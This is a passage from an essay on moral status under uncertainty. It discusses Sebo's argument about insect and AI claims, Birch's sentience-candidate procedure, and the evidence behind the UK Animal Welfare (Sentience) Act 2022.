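If the town multiplies the harm to the animals by the probability that they are sentient, it should spray a small marsh but not a large one. If it assumes they are sentient, it should spray neither. Sebo does not choose between these methods. His argument relies only on the claim that the moral weight of possibly sentient animals is not always zero.

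Applying the same numbers to the whole world gives an alarming result. The quintillion insects now alive would count for as much as a trillion people, more than a hundred times the human population. Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't avoid this, because one in a thousand passes Sebo's threshold. AI could make the problem worse, since *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) points out that millions of copies of one system could run at once.

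Sebo replies that insects and AI systems may have fewer and weaker rights than human beings, and that even human rights allow for self-defence. A court could not hear each insect's claim separately, but it could hear one claim on behalf of billions, which he calls "the ultimate class action lawsuit". He also says that if people cannot give all these beings what they deserve, it does not follow that they deserve nothing, since legal systems already fail many human beings who are still persons.

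These replies address the worry that insect rights would be impractical. They do not really solve the problem of scale, because a weak claim multiplied by a quintillion is still enormous. Solving it requires denying that small claims always add up, as many philosophers do. They think that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one person's death, and Regan said something similar about the million dogs. On this view, every insect can have some weight without a swarm outweighing a child. A strict utilitarian has to accept that a large enough swarm would outweigh the child, or find better estimates.

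The expected harm of spraying the small marsh equals one illness, but the actual harm is either zero, if insects cannot suffer, or equal to a thousand illnesses, if they can. The same uncertainty applies to every insect, so including more of them does not average it out, whereas an insurance company can average out its risk across a million drivers. This makes research into insect minds unusually valuable, and it favours precautions that cost little while the research goes on, such as draining the marsh before the mosquitoes breed.

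Giving moral status to beings that lack it can also do harm. *From cacophony to hierarchy* warns that concern for AI welfare could waste scarce resources and make it harder to control AI for safety. Sebo accepts that such mistakes can harm beings that do have moral status, but he thinks that excluding whole groups is generally worse. His view is plausible for protections that require little sacrifice, and much less so for those that require a lot.

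### Birch's procedure

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offers a way to take precautions without a probability estimate. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he starts from a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, which people with very different moral views can share. The procedure he builds on this duty has two main stages.

First, experts ask whether an animal or a system is a "sentience candidate". It qualifies if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is also rich enough to identify what might harm it and design precautions. If the evidence falls short but more research might change that, it can become a priority for investigation instead.

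Then people have to decide which precautions are proportionate to the risk. Birch does not want scientists to settle this, because it depends on values as well as facts. He would give the task to panels of ordinary citizens, who would put four questions to each proposal:

1. Is it permissible in principle, or does it violate someone's rights?
2. Would it reduce the risk enough?
3. Does it go further than necessary?
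4. Is it consistent with how we treat similar risks elsewhere?

One of Birch's citizen panels could conclude that people should stun crabs before boiling them without concluding that nobody may eat crabs. This approach avoids the swamping problem because panels don't multiply anything by very large numbers. But it is less precise than Sebo's method, and two panels might reach different answers to the same question. Most citizens also eat some of the animals they would be judging, though they would at least have to hear the evidence first.

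AI makes the first stage harder. A language model learns from human writing, much of it about feelings, so it can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. Birch calls this the gaming problem. It doesn't arise when an injured octopus guards its wound, because the octopus hasn't learned that behavior from written descriptions of injured animals. Researchers therefore have to look for evidence in how an AI system works as well as in its output.

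### Octopuses, crabs and the British act

Birch helped to develop this approach while working on British law. In 2021 the government was preparing a bill on animal sentience that covered only vertebrates. It asked him and his colleagues to review the evidence on cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs, lobsters and prawns. They examined more than 300 scientific studies against eight criteria:

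1. The animal has nociceptors, which are nerve cells that detect damage.
2. It has brain regions that bring together information from different senses.
3. Its nociceptors have connections to those regions.
4. Painkillers or anaesthetics change its response to injury.
5. It weighs the risk of injury against the chance of a reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
7. It learns to associate injury with other things, beyond simply getting used to it.
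8. It values painkillers when it is injured.

No single criterion proves sentience. A reflex can pull a limb away from a flame without any feeling, so the behavioural criteria require responses that a simple reflex would not explain. In one experiment on the fifth criterion, researchers gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were less likely to abandon a preferred type of shell than a less preferred one. In another study, an octopus injected with acid avoided the chamber where it had received the injection, and came to prefer one where it had received a local anaesthetic.

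The team was highly confident that octopuses met seven of the criteria, which it classed as very strong evidence of sentience. True crabs met five, which it classed as strong evidence. The evidence for squid, lobsters and some other groups was weaker, partly because researchers had studied them less. The team recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods anyway, so that no animal would be excluded merely because nobody had yet done the right experiment on it.

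The government agreed, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers all vertebrates except humans, and all cephalopods and decapods. Its legal effect is modest. The act set up a committee that can report on whether ministers have given "all due regard" to a policy's possible harm to the welfare of animals as sentient beings. The responsible minister must respond to the report in Parliament within three months, but may reject the committee's advice. The act gives animals no right to sue and places no duties on fishermen or cooks, so it did not itself ban boiling lobsters alive.

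In the act, Parliament accepted that an octopus can matter for its own sake, without making any animal a person or asking whether an octopus could bear duties, sign a contract or belong to the human community. The act also lets a minister add other invertebrates to its list by regulation, without a new act of Parliament. Bees could be added if the evidence about them became strong enough, but an AI system could not, because the list is only for animals.
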